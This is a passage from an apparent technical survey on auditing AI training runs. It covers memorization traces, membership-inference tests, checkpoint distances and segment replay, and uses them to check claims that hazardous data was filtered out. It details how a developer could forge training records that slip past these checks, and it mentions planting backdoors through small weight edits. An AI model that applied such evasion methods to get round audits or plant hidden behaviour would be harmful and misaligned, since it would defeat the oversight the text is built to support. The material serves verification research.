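Here Φ(x) describes how the loss on x responds to changes in the weights, and u(z) is the update that z contributes. The loss on x falls if the two align, rises if they oppose each other, and stays the same if they are at right angles, however large the update is.

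The researchers applied this to texts that the finished Pythia models could reproduce word for word. Texts that occurred more than five times in the training data aligned most strongly with their own updates, but updates from other data worked against them, so the model needed the repetitions to retain them. Updates from other data barely worked against rarer memorized texts. This opposition was weaker in larger models, which fits earlier findings that larger models forget less. The study chose its rare texts because the final model had retained them, so the results don't show that a hazardous document used once would persist in the same way. The researchers also had to estimate part of each update because the Pythia checkpoints lack the optimizer's state.

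A trace can also reappear. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on Wikipedia text containing email addresses, each of which occurred only once. They saved ten checkpoints per pass and prompted each one 25,000 times to see which addresses it produced. Some addresses appeared at one checkpoint, disappeared, and returned later. Others first appeared well after the segment of training data that contained them. The researchers traced 177 of these late addresses to the segment just before they appeared, removed the texts there that shared names with the addresses, and trained again. Only 10 of the 177 still appeared.

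So a rise between two checkpoints does not prove that the developer used the text in that segment. The developer may have used the text earlier and related material later. The addresses in this study were all in the training data, but related material could plausibly also improve a model's predictions of a document it never trained on. Before accusing a developer, an auditor would have to check whether predictions also improved for matched documents on the same subject that were not in the training data.

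### One text or thousands

Individual texts give a much weaker signal than the heat maps might suggest. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Pythia checkpoints from step 97,000 to compare texts used before that step with texts scheduled for later. Because the developer had shuffled the data, the two groups should not differ in any other way, and classifiers that examined only the words could not tell them apart. On models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, none of six published membership tests did significantly better than chance (an AUC of 0.5). The 2.8-billion result means little if Wang and colleagues used the mislabelled model. They note that stronger tests can succeed but require pretraining many reference models.

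*OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports better results, with an average AUC of 0.68 for the best of 18 tests on OLMo 2 models. Detection depended mainly on the type of text and worked best on curated mathematics problems. Recent use in training seems to make a text only slightly easier to detect. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and found slightly better detection for the most recent texts and then a plateau.

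These tests mostly examine one checkpoint at a time. An auditor with the checkpoints from before and after a training segment can measure how much the model's loss on a text changed between them, which should help because the text's own difficulty largely cancels out. But Choi and colleagues found that results for trained and unseen texts overlap, so a single change in loss is still poor evidence that the segment included the text.

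Documents that a developer claims to have excluded have no declared position in the run, so an auditor can't correlate them with the training order. The auditor can instead give them their own row in the heat map and look for a checkpoint at which their average score rises above that of matched non-members. Suppose that training on a text raises its score by 0.01 nats and that the jumps of individual texts vary by about 0.1 for unrelated reasons. For one document, the noise is ten times the signal. Averaging over 10,000 independent documents shrinks the noise to 0.001, so if the developer used them all in one segment, the rise would be ten times the noise. If the developer used only 100 of them, the average would rise by 0.0001, a tenth of the noise.

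## How strong a trace one inserted document leaves

Published checkpoints show a model's loss on a text falling when training reaches that text, but they don't show what the loss would have been without it. To measure this difference, researchers insert documents into a training run and compare the resulting model with one trained without them.

### One training stage, run twice

The OLMo 2 mid-training stage described earlier suits this experiment because the Allen Institute for AI has released the starting checkpoint with its optimizer state, the data, and the random seed that fixes the data order. Banaei and colleagues rebuilt that order and trained on the same chunks, but replaced those at 24,081 positions (0.2% of the total) with their own documents. The institute's official run from the same seed served as the control.

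The experiment used 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and question-and-answer posts from StackExchange. The two documents in a pair came from the same source, had similar lengths, and were about equally hard for the starting checkpoint to predict. A coin flip decided which one went into training, so the other is a nearly ideal matched non-member. Some pairs tested repetition or text already in the training data, and 278 compared LaTeX and PDF versions of papers.

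The main results are based on 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared once and was new to the model. To check that the documents were new, the researchers searched all 8.3 tebibytes of the model's released training data for shared passages of 40 words or more, and replaced 156 candidates that overlapped. The search could have missed shorter overlaps and paraphrases.

For each document, they calculated a gain, which is the control model's loss minus the loss of the model trained with the insertions. They then subtracted the held-out partner's gain from the inserted document's gain. Suppose the loss on an inserted paper is 2.40 in the control model and 2.33 in the model trained with the insertions, while the loss on its partner is 2.42 and 2.38. The gains are 0.07 and 0.04, so training on the paper itself accounts for 0.03 of the 0.07.

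The average over the 4,832 pairs was +0.0221 nats per token, so one exposure made each token of a document about 2.2% more probable on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. The standard error was 0.0004, so chance can't explain the average. Individual pairs varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.0309.

These figures come from one stage of training of one billion-parameter model, at learning rates well below those of early pretraining. The researchers also started every inserted document at the beginning of a chunk, as they did when scoring it. This probably made detection a little easier than it would be for ordinary training data, which is not aligned so neatly.

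### One document or a dozen

The effect of a single exposure is easy to measure on average but hard to detect in a given document. The test caught only 3.8% of inserted documents at a false-positive rate of 1%, even with the control run as the reference model. Dividing each document's gain by an estimate of its token-level noise raised the detection rate to 8.8%. This standardized score gives more weight to documents whose gain is consistent across many tokens.

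If the developer used only a tiny share of the suspect documents, nearly all flagged documents are false positives, as the earlier example of a million filtered documents showed. If the developer used half of the suspect documents, 79% of those flagged by the plain score would be true positives.

StackExchange posts were much easier to judge than arXiv papers, although the average effect was about the same (+0.0251 for posts and +0.0232 for papers). The AUC was 0.962 for the posts and 0.718 for the papers, because the papers' gains varied more for unrelated reasons. A threshold set separately for each source caught 52% of the posts and 5.5% of the papers. Scoring the first 4,096 tokens of a paper instead of the first 16 raised the AUC from 0.587 to 0.726, and scoring the rest added almost nothing. Hazardous technical documents probably resemble the papers more than the posts.

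Collections are a different matter. Let d be the average effect divided by its standard deviation, here 0.71. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting real training needs roughly

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / d)²

pairs, where the two numbers come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. This gives 12.3, so 13 pairs. When the researchers repeatedly drew 13 pairs from their data, the test succeeded in 81% of the draws. With a false-alarm risk of one in a thousand, more fitting for an accusation, the same formula gives 31 pairs. All of this assumes that the developer used every suspect document and that the auditor has a proper match for each.

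It also assumes a good reference model. No real auditor has a model identical to the suspect one except for the suspect documents, so Banaei and colleagues tried weaker substitutes:

| Reference model | AUC | Caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official run, same data order | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| Official run, different data order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Checkpoint from before the stage | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
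| None (loss alone) | 0.519 | 1.4% | Not reported |

A retrained model works well as a reference, because two runs on the same data in a different order gave nearly the same losses. But the second official run used exactly the right data mixture, which an outsider would struggle to reproduce from a published description. An auditor with the full training record could get close by repeating the training stage on the declared data.

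The old checkpoint requires nothing extra and is what an auditor with only saved checkpoints would use. It performs poorly here because a training stage of 50 billion tokens separates it from the final model, and losses on all sorts of text changed in between. Comparing two neighbouring checkpoints should work better, but the study did not test how many documents an auditor would then need.

### Repetition

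Developers often train on valuable text several times, and a cheating developer would have reason to do the same with a small set of hazardous documents. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the effect on arXiv papers grew roughly in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.0232 nats for one copy to 0.0802 for four, 0.1593 for eight and 0.7258 for 32. Putting four copies close together, within 1% of the run, had nearly the same effect as spreading them out (0.0757).

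Detection of individual papers improved more slowly at first because the variation between papers also grew. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test detected 6% of papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. The test therefore needs between four and eight insertions to detect most papers. These percentages are rough because each count had only about 100 pairs, so one or two held-out papers determined the threshold.

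*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) also found that when the training data of a small GPT-2 model already contained eight exact copies of a passage, adding a ninth still left a detectable trace. The detection score was 0.74, on a scale where 0 means guessing, but the experiment used only 85 passages.

The number of copies needed to leave a trace changes with model size and the length of the training run. *Hubble* describes models with 1 or 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 100 or 500 billion tokens. For each combination of model size and dataset size, the researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with book passages, biographies and test questions added. They randomly assigned each of these texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The additions came to 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller dataset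 and 0.016% of the larger.

On the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, a test using only the loss on book passages had an AUC of 0.54 for texts inserted once, 0.56 for four copies, 0.73 for 16 and 0.996 for 64. The 1-billion-parameter model needed 64 copies to reach 0.73. So a larger model memorizes from fewer repetitions, and the OLMo 2 figures may understate the effect of a single exposure on a leading model. But the same number of copies left weaker memorization after 500 billion tokens of training than after 100 billion, and leading developers train on many trillions.

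The *Hubble* tests had no reference model, which partly explains why single copies were hard to detect. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten insertion experiments in one training run of the OLMo 2 design, on 210 billion tokens. They too found that tests based on loss gave no signal for ordinary text used once. Text with a very rare token attached was easier to detect, but a developer hiding its data is unlikely to add one.

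### How the trace peaks and fades

Traces in the final model are a misleading measure of how much the model forgot during training. In the OLMo 2 experiment, documents inserted near the beginning of the stage left about as strong a trace in the final model as those inserted near the end, so the model might seem to have forgotten nothing over tens of billions of tokens. To test this, Banaei and colleagues scored every document at each of the 24 checkpoints.

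Until a document's insertion, its gain matched its partner's to within 0.0011 nats on average. At the next checkpoint the effect jumped, and then it declined for the rest of the run. Both the height of the jump and the rate of decline depended on the timing:

| Insertion | Effect at the next checkpoint | Share left at the end | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | About 0.018 |
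| After step 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | About 0.018 |

The learning rate explains both patterns. It was highest at the start of the stage and fell steadily to zero, so an early document changed the weights more than a late one. But the steps that followed an early document also had higher learning rates, so they overwrote more of its trace. Halfway through the stage, the learning rate had dropped to half its initial value, and only a quarter of the stage's total learning rate, summed over all steps, remained. In this run the stronger initial trace and the greater forgetting almost cancelled out, but they might not under another schedule.

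*Octen-WebGR* (2026) trains a language model for a very different task, answering search queries by generating a web page's identifier. How well the model retained a query and its page again depended on the learning rate when it trained on them and on the total learning rate afterwards.

An auditor with only the final OLMo 2 model therefore couldn't tell when a document entered training. The final effect was larger for later insertions, but only by 0.00036 nats per 1,000 steps, which is tiny compared with the variation of 0.03 between pairs. Kuditipudi and colleagues could detect training order in finished models only by pooling very many texts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned a model to report which stage an alias came from, with about 80% accuracy, but each stage was a long block of training on similar facts.

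A series of checkpoints shows much more directly when the model was trained on particular documents. If a group of documents has no effect at step 7,000 and a clear one at step 8,000, the developer probably used them in between, a window of about 2.1 billion tokens. The trace can also be stronger in these checkpoints than in the final model. For documents inserted early, the first reading after insertion was almost five times as high as the last. The true peak was higher still, because an average of 495 steps passed between an insertion and the next checkpoint.

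Bordt and Pawelczyk measured the loss at shorter intervals. They replaced whole batches at known steps with other text of the same kind, and compared the model with the official one, which never trained on the replacement text. The loss on a replacement batch fell immediately but reached its lowest point about 25 steps later. They suspect the delay occurs because the optimizer carries part of each update into the next ones. The loss then rose back to the level of the official model.

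Widely spaced checkpoints lose much of this advantage. In the OLMo 2 run, 68% of the first measured effect remained after another 1,000 to 2,000 steps, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000.

*Hubble* trained six more one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, confining the inserted texts to one half or one quarter of the run. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the final model showed no memorization of them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorized them more than when they were spread over the whole run. Checkpoints saved every 2,000 steps showed that memorization rose during the insertions and declined once they stopped, even for texts inserted 256 times.

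The *Hubble* models went through far more forgetting, which may explain why this result differs from the OLMo 2 result, where early documents left traces no fainter than late ones did. The learning rates of all the steps after the first quarter add up to about 6 for *Hubble*, whereas those of the entire OLMo 2 stage add up to about 0.9. This comparison is rough because the two designs differ in other ways too. *Hubble* also looked for memorization without subtracting the results of a nearly identical control, so it would have missed traces as small as those in the OLMo 2 experiment.

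The timing of hidden training therefore matters a lot for an audit of filtering. If a developer trained on hazardous documents early in pretraining, the finished model might retain little trace of them, even if they were repeated many times, but checkpoints saved at the time would still contain a strong trace.

### What post-training leaves behind

Most released assistants have gone through post-training, so Banaei and colleagues put both of their models through the complete official procedure, with identical data and settings. The average effect of one exposure fell to 70% of its original size after training on example answers, then rose to 90% after training on comparisons between answers, and was 89% after reinforcement learning.

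Post-training still made the trace harder to use. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, mainly because the variation between documents grew. By the formula above, an auditor would need about 21 matched pairs instead of 13. The documents with the largest effects before post-training often did not have the largest effects afterwards (the correlation was 0.32). For StackExchange posts, the easiest texts to detect, the AUC dropped from 0.962 to 0.745. These results assume that the auditor's reference model has had the same post-training, as the control did here. If the developer saved a checkpoint before post-training, an auditor would do better to test that one.

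### Gains on text the model never trained on

The held-out documents in the OLMo 2 experiment also became easier to predict. ArXiv papers that neither model trained on gained an average of 0.0421 nats per token, compared with the 0.0232 that one exposure added. Unused Wikipedia pages gained 0.0107 and unused StackExchange posts 0.0066. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv, so the most likely explanation is domain spillover, where training on some papers helps the model predict others.

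Some of the shift could have come from differences in how the runs were set up, since the official run used 256 GPUs and the repeat used 16. But two official runs with different data orders differed by only 0.0001 nats on average for unused text, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain much of the shift. The experiment also can't isolate the spillover from any single document, because the researchers inserted thousands together.

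Spillover can produce a false positive with high statistical confidence. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers they had never inserted with StackExchange posts, and in more than 99.9% of trials the test wrongly identified the papers as used. A larger sample would only make the wrong result look more certain, because the difference in subject matter between the papers and the posts doesn't average out.

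Related training data can affect more than a model's loss. Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and its accuracy on the separate and harder ARC-Challenge rose by 6.2 percentage points. They found no such effect between experiments on unrelated subjects. In another experiment, they removed every exact copy of 1,000 passages from the training data. The official model could complete all of these passages word for word, and many were software licences or other boilerplate. A new model trained without the exact copies still completed 74.4% of them. Verbatim recall is therefore weak evidence that a developer used a particular document if similar versions of it are common.

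This error is likely when checking a claim that hazardous biology was filtered out. The developer will normally have kept lawful biology, such as textbooks, genetics papers and material on vaccines, and that text will improve the model's predictions of the excluded documents. The simple memorization score would count this improvement as memorization, as in the earlier example of a segment with a lot of chemistry. Even a small amount of related text can have this effect, since the inserted arXiv papers made up only about 0.12% of the tokens in the OLMo 2 stage. A segment with somewhat more lawful biology than the one before could produce a bigger jump on hazardous documents than a single exposure to them would.

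Ordinary biology papers would be better matched non-members than average web text, but still imperfect. If lawful training data helps the model more with ordinary papers than with hazardous ones, the comparison could hide training on the hazardous ones. The best match would be equally hazardous text that the developer could not have obtained. Documents written after the training run would qualify, though their later date may mean they differ in style and subject. Commissioning new ones would also produce more of the material that filtering is supposed to keep out of circulation.

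Comparing the subject with a reference model trained on all the declared data offers a way around this. The reference model benefits from the same lawful biology, so the comparison cancels that benefit out. Spillover could then help the auditor, because hidden training on one set of hazardous papers would probably also improve the model's predictions of related papers, including ones the developer never used. The OLMo 2 experiment was in effect a case of this kind. Relative to the control, the repeated run contained 60.8 million undeclared tokens of arXiv papers, and its predictions of other arXiv papers revealed them. An auditor might thus detect undeclared data in a subject without having the actual documents. The gain alone would not show whether those documents were hazardous, since undeclared but lawful biology could produce it too.

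## Tests of memorization checks against simulated false records

Replaying a whole training run would expose most false records but usually takes too much compute. If a developer falsified one of 18 segments, an auditor who can replay only two has a one-in-nine chance of picking it. Choi and colleagues therefore wanted checks that take little enough compute to run on every segment. They falsified training records in four ways and compared them with honest ones to find out what such checks can detect.

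Most of the experiments used the GPT-2 run described earlier, with its 18 segments of 1,000 steps. The memorization checks usually sampled only 1% of each segment's text, about 4.9 million tokens. The text came from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. For hidden data of a different kind, the researchers used code from GitHub. They did not simulate developers who pick convenient starting weights or tailor the data order, because the seed rule prevents both.

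The researchers call these cases a starting point and don't claim to have covered every way to cheat. Their results are mostly plots in which a false segment stands out from honest ones, so it is hard to tell from them how often an auditor would be right.

### Two runs joined together

A developer that trained on hazardous documents early in a run could train a second model on harmless text and combine the two runs into one record. The early checkpoints would come from the harmless run and the later ones from the real run, so the record would end in the true final weights without listing the hazardous documents.

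The simplest check on such a record is the distance that the weights moved in each segment:

distance over segment i = ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖

The auditor calculates the distance between two checkpoints by squaring the change in each weight, adding the squares and taking the square root. If a model had only three weights and they changed by 1, 2 and 2, the distance would be 3. Separate training runs usually end up far apart, even if the models work equally well, so joining two runs requires an unusually large move between checkpoints. Jia and colleagues had already proposed looking for such outliers in ownership disputes. When Choi and colleagues switched from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint, the distance jumped at the switch.

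The join was also visible in the memorization scores. In an honest run, the trace of a text fades gradually over the following checkpoints, but in the joined record the traces of the earlier segments stopped abruptly at the switch, because the later checkpoints came from a model with a different history. An auditor has to test older segments to notice this, since a checkpoint after the join may have memorized its most recent text normally. The published heat map for this case uses all of the training text. A 1% sample might not show the break as clearly, because old traces are fainter than fresh ones.

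This second sign would probably be weaker if the real run had used both the harmless text listed for the early segments and the hazardous documents, because the later checkpoints would then have memorized some of the listed text. The jump in distance should remain, because the two runs would still have reached different weights.

### Checkpoints blended from real ones

A developer could try to hide the jump by spreading it over several segments. It would invent checkpoints that lie on a straight line between two real ones:

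W = (1 − a)·W_A + a·W_B

Here W_A and W_B are the real checkpoints, and a rises from 0 to 1. If a weight is 0.8 in W_A and 0.4 in W_B, it is 0.7 in the blend with a = 0.25. If W_A and W_B are a distance of 12 apart and a normal segment covers 2, five blended checkpoints divide the jump into six moves of normal size.

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 honestly up to the fifth checkpoint, then fabricated the rest of the record by blending that checkpoint's weights towards those of a final checkpoint. They chose the blending coefficient a at each step so that the loss on unseen text followed exactly the same curve as in an honest run, so an auditor could not have detected the fabrication from that curve alone.

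The memorization heat map, made with 1% of the text, did reveal the forgery because its diagonal was missing at the blended checkpoints. Those checkpoints did not come from training, so the model did not improve most on each segment's text at that segment's own checkpoint. Choi and colleagues found the same when they blended between the 67th and 80th checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The memorization check is more useful here than in the other three cases, because a careful forger can make both the loss curve and the distances look normal.

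A forger might try to restore the diagonal by training each blended checkpoint on the text listed for it. The researchers expect this to move the weights much further, so the distance check might catch it, but they did not test this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls the random data order and the memorization check "powerful defenses". It adds that research on these protocols has considered dishonest data, starting weights and checkpoints but not dishonest training code, such as code that pulls the model towards a chosen set of weights while training it on the declared text. The report suggests that memorization checks might help against such code too.

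### Skipped data and the upper bound

When a developer skips part of a segment, the declared texts are a mixture of used texts, which tend to have high memorization jumps, and skipped texts, which behave like unseen text. Choi and colleagues estimate the share of skipped texts from the low end of the mixture's distribution of jumps.

The auditor first measures the jumps of the held-out texts and finds the threshold below which a chosen share p of them fall, say 10%. The next step is to measure F, the share of the segment's declared texts that fall below the same threshold. Texts that the developer really used seldom have such low jumps. Call the share that do f. If the developer skipped a share κ of the segment, then

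F = κ·p + (1 − κ)·f

The auditor does not know f for a suspicious segment, but it can't be negative. So F is at least κ·p, which gives an upper bound on the share skipped:

κ ≤ λ = F / p

Suppose that 10% of unseen texts and 0.5% of trained texts fall below the threshold, and that the developer skipped half of the segment. The skipped half contributes 5 percentage points and the trained half contributes 0.25, so 5.25% of the declared texts fall below the threshold. Dividing by 10% gives a bound of 0.525, slightly above the true share of 0.5. With the same assumed rates, the four levels that the researchers simulated would give:

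| Share of the segment skipped | Declared texts below the threshold | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.975% | 0.0975 |
| 50% | 5.25% | 0.525 |
| 95% | 9.525% | 0.9525 |

In the GPT-2 experiment, the bound was close to zero for honest segments and consistently distinguished them from segments with even 5% of the text missing. The researchers repeated the calculation with 20 random seeds, using 1% of the text each time. A 1% sample is large enough because it still contains 4,800 texts, assuming each is 1,024 tokens long. At the rates in the table, a sample from an honest segment would have about 24 texts below the threshold, and one from a segment with 5% missing would have about 47. Chance would typically shift these counts by only five to seven.

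The threshold has to be low. If the auditor used the median, half of the unseen texts would fall below it, but so would many of the trained ones. With 45% of trained texts below the median, the bound for an honest segment would be 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9, which is useless. The researchers recommend keeping p well below one half and repeating the calculation with several values to check that the result is stable.

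The derivation assumes that the threshold would be the same whether or not the developer had skipped anything. The bound still holds if this is somewhat wrong, because the trained texts can't contribute less than zero. The derivation also assumes, more importantly, that the developer skipped texts at random, so that the skipped texts resemble the held-out ones. Even in the simulations, the calculated bound was sometimes below the true share. This can happen when almost no trained texts and slightly fewer skipped texts than expected fall below the threshold.

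The error could be much larger if a developer skipped one particular subject. Because of the domain spillover described earlier, the skipped texts may have fairly high jumps if the developer trained on similar ones. Suppose that only 4% of the skipped texts fall below the threshold instead of 10%. If the developer skipped half of the segment, 2.25% of the segment's declared texts would fall below the threshold. The calculated bound would then be 0.225, less than half the true share of 0.5.

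A high bound means only that the check can't rule out skipping, so the auditor would replay the segment to find out whether the developer skipped anything. Choi and colleagues found that the bound was not tight on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, even when nothing was missing. The jumps of trained and unseen texts overlap too much in that model, so f is not close to zero. If 6% of trained texts fell below a 10% threshold, for example, an honest segment would have a bound of 0.6. The bound was tight on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and on the Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion.

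Wider gaps between checkpoints also loosen the bound, because memorization of texts from early in the segment has had more time to fade. On the 1-billion-parameter model, the bound for honestly reported segments rose with the gap but was still only about 0.05 at 5,000 steps, for thresholds of 10% and 20%. A developer could therefore save checkpoints less often and still let an auditor detect large omissions.

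### Hidden addition

Falsely claiming to have filtered out data always involves training on undeclared data, and the memorization checks did not detect this. Choi and colleagues added data to the 1st, 10th or 18th segment of the GPT-2 run, using either 50% more web text (about 245 million tokens) or 5% more text in the form of GitHub code. In each case, the declared texts looked the same as in an honest run.

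The check misses the hidden texts because the auditor measures memorization only on texts that the record lists. The model did train on those, and it memorized them much as it would have without the extra data. The auditor cannot measure memorization of the hidden texts without knowing what they are. The simulation covers only the case where the hidden text is unknown, as it would be if the developer used hazardous documents from outside the collection it filtered. It did not include an auditor who has the documents that a filter removed and can test them directly.

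The distance check did respond to the hidden data. In the plots, the weights moved visibly further in the altered segments than in their neighbours, both with 50% more web text and with 5% more code. As a rough estimate for extra training of the same kind, assume that all steps are equally large. Then 50% more steps would move the weights 50% further if every step pointed in the same direction. If the directions were unrelated, the weights would move about 22% further, because distance would grow with the square root of the number of steps. Real training probably falls in between.

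By the same reasoning, 5% more steps would add only 2.5% to 5%. Code may have had a larger effect than its amount suggests because it pushes the weights in directions that web text rarely does. Hazardous biology data might stand out less than code, especially if the developer has declared plenty of lawful biology data with similar effects on the weights.

Smaller additions are harder to spot. In another experiment, with the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, Choi and colleagues added 1/32 more text of the same kind to the 1st, 72nd or 143rd segment. They report a suspicious spike in distance for the middle segment but not for the other two. Replay could still distinguish the altered segments from honest ones, as it did in the GPT-2 experiments, but the auditor has to know which segments to replay.

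Choosing which segments to check requires an estimate of how far the weights should have moved in each one. The normal distance changes during a run, partly because the learning rate does, so a single threshold won't work for every segment. Researchers have suggested replaying a few segments on the declared data to estimate the normal distance for the rest. This also helps against a developer that spreads hidden data evenly over the whole run, because the weights would then move slightly too far in every segment and no segment would stand out from its neighbours.

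An auditor who replayed three of the 18 segments at random would miss all the hidden data about 10% of the time if half of the segments contained some, and 83% of the time if just one did. In the second case, the auditor would depend on the distance check to find it.

### How substitution weakens the distance check

Substitution should keep the total movement of the weights about normal, because the developer skips as much declared text as it secretly adds. Choi and colleagues rely on the skipped-data bound to catch substitution. If the developer replaced half of a segment, the bound in the earlier example would be 0.525, and the auditor would replay the segment.

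Each check makes up for the other's gaps only when the substitution is large. If the developer replaced 1% of the segment, the bound would rise from 0.05 to about 0.06. In a sample of 4,800 texts, about 29 would fall below the threshold instead of 24, a difference within chance variation. But 1% of a GPT-2 segment is 4.9 million tokens, or nearly a thousand documents of 5,000 tokens each.

The researchers explain this combination but report no simulation of it, so it is uncertain how well substitution hides the extra distance. Matching the number of steps would remove the part of the jump that comes from extra training, but not necessarily the part that comes from training on a different kind of text. The experiment with GitHub code doesn't separate the two.

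### The combined procedure

Choi and colleagues put these checks into one procedure, which starts with the whole record and then goes through it segment by segment.

1. The auditor confirms that the last checkpoint in the record matches the model under investigation.
2. The auditor hashes the data, calculates the seed, and works out the required data order and held-out texts.
3. The auditor checks that the starting weights match the seed and rejects the record if they don't.
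4. In each segment, the auditor measures the loss on a sample of the declared texts at both the starting and the ending checkpoint. The auditor also measures the loss on some held-out texts and on texts from elsewhere in the run.
5. The auditor uses these losses to test whether the model followed the declared data order. If the result is unconvincing, the auditor tries a larger sample, and if that fails too, investigates further or rejects the record.
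6. The auditor lists a segment for replay if the skipped-data bound is too high, if the loss on held-out text changes abruptly, or if the weights moved unusually far compared with nearby segments.
7. The auditor adds some randomly chosen segments to the list.
8. The auditor replays every segment on the list and checks that the resulting weights are close enough to the reported ones.

If the weights from a replay differ too much from the reported weights, the auditor can repeat the replay several times to see how much the results vary. A reported checkpoint far outside that range is strong evidence of a false record. If every check passes, the auditor accepts the record.

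The cost before any replay is 1.3% of the computation used for training. Suppose the auditor samples 1% of each segment. Scoring those texts at two checkpoints is equivalent to scoring 2% of the data once. The held-out texts and the comparison texts from elsewhere in the run add 1% each, for a total of 4%. Measuring a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text, because the software doesn't have to work out how to change the weights. So the cost is

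4 × 1% × ⅓ ≈ 1.3%

The count assumes that the auditor reuses the same held-out and comparison texts at every checkpoint. It leaves out hashing, which takes comparatively little computation, and the wider heat map that exposed the joined runs. Scoring each segment's sample at ten checkpoints instead of two would add about 2.7%. Replay soon takes more computation than all of this. Each GPT-2 segment is one eighteenth of the run, so replaying three would bring the total to about 18% of the original training computation.

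The researchers don't specify how large a skipped-data bound or a change in distance should trigger a replay, or how many random segments the auditor should add. Stricter thresholds would catch more false segments, but the auditor would also have to replay more honest ones. Without these values, nobody can calculate how often the whole procedure would reject an honest developer or accept a dishonest one, which are the two error rates in the formal definition of Proof-of-Training-Data.

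### Small additions, small weight changes and false settings

Choi and colleagues state that their tests would miss a modest amount of hidden data in a few segments. They say the procedure therefore can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, either of which may involve very little text. The same weakness affects claims that hazardous documents were filtered out, if a few such documents are enough to matter.

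The procedure can also miss small direct changes to the weights. Other research has shown that someone can plant a backdoor by altering a model without training it on more text. A small enough change adds little to the distance, does not affect the memorization scores, and may fall within the tolerance that a replay allows for hardware differences.

The distance check can also mislead an auditor who has been given the wrong learning rate, because how far the weights move depends on the learning rate as well as on the data. Replaying the segment at the reported rate should reveal the mismatch, but a segment with a normal-looking distance might never be selected for replay. The researchers leave open whether a developer could exploit this gap without making the model worse. They also warn that combining several methods of cheating might defeat checks that catch each one separately.

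The experiments used only small language models. The researchers note that image models, which often train on a smaller dataset many times over, might need different tests.

Later researchers have doubted that statistical checks are enough on their own. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) secretly altered training updates to change particular answers of a 4-billion-parameter model. They succeeded 86% of the time, whether or not they had to pass a memorization check. They tested only an adapted version of that check, without the distance check or replay, so the result doesn't apply to the full procedure. Liu and Sharma likewise concluded from their comparison that the statistical method can't reliably detect hidden addition. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for verifying training runs in scientific research, therefore combines statistical tests with replays of randomly chosen segments. The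 researcher has to commit to the checkpoints before learning which segments will be replayed.

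## Replaying parts of the training run

The memorization and distance checks can only mark a segment as suspicious, but replaying it on the declared data tests it directly. The auditor doesn't need to know what any hidden documents contain, because training on them should produce different weights than training on the declared data alone. Replay exposed the hidden additions in the GPT-2 experiments this way. However, even replaying an honestly reported segment rarely gives exactly the same weights, and an auditor can usually replay only a few segments.

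### Measuring the mismatch

Choi and colleagues measure the gap between the two results relative to how far the weights moved:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [½ (‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)]

Here Wᵢ₋₁ is the starting checkpoint, Wᵢ is the reported end of the segment, and Ŵᵢ is the end that the auditor reached. Suppose a model has two weights that start at (0, 0) and reportedly end at (3, 4), a distance of 5. If the replay ends at (3.01, 4), the gap is 0.01 and the error is 0.002. If it ends at (4, 3), the gap is 1.41 and the error is 0.28. The error can't exceed 2, which it reaches if the reported weights never moved.

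Dividing the gap by the distance the weights moved makes segments comparable. A gap of 0.01 is trivial in a segment that moved the weights by 5, but not in a late segment that moved them by only 0.02 because the learning rate was near zero. A segment counts as reproducible if an honest repeat would have an error below a tolerance ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. Raising ε lets more false segments pass but rejects fewer honest ones.

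Jia and colleagues advised setting the tolerance before the audit, since it depends on the hardware, the model, the data and the length of the segment. They replayed the segments with the largest weight changes in each pass over the data, because honest updates tend to be small and a forger who wants to save computation has to make big jumps. A developer hiding documents has already run the full training and doesn't need such jumps, so its false segments may look ordinary. The auditor should therefore also replay some segments chosen at random.

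### Why honest repeats give different weights

Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer rounds every result to three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding 100 to that gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) give an example with actual number formats in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. They add 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic and round the total to 16 bits. The result is 23.390625 in that order, but 23.375 if the last two numbers are swapped.

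Training involves an enormous number of such sums, and chips split them up differently because they have different numbers of processing units. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes. Some programs multiply and add in a single operation that rounds once, while others use two operations and round twice. Apple's graphics chips replace extremely small numbers with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. The same random seed also produces different random numbers on different platforms.

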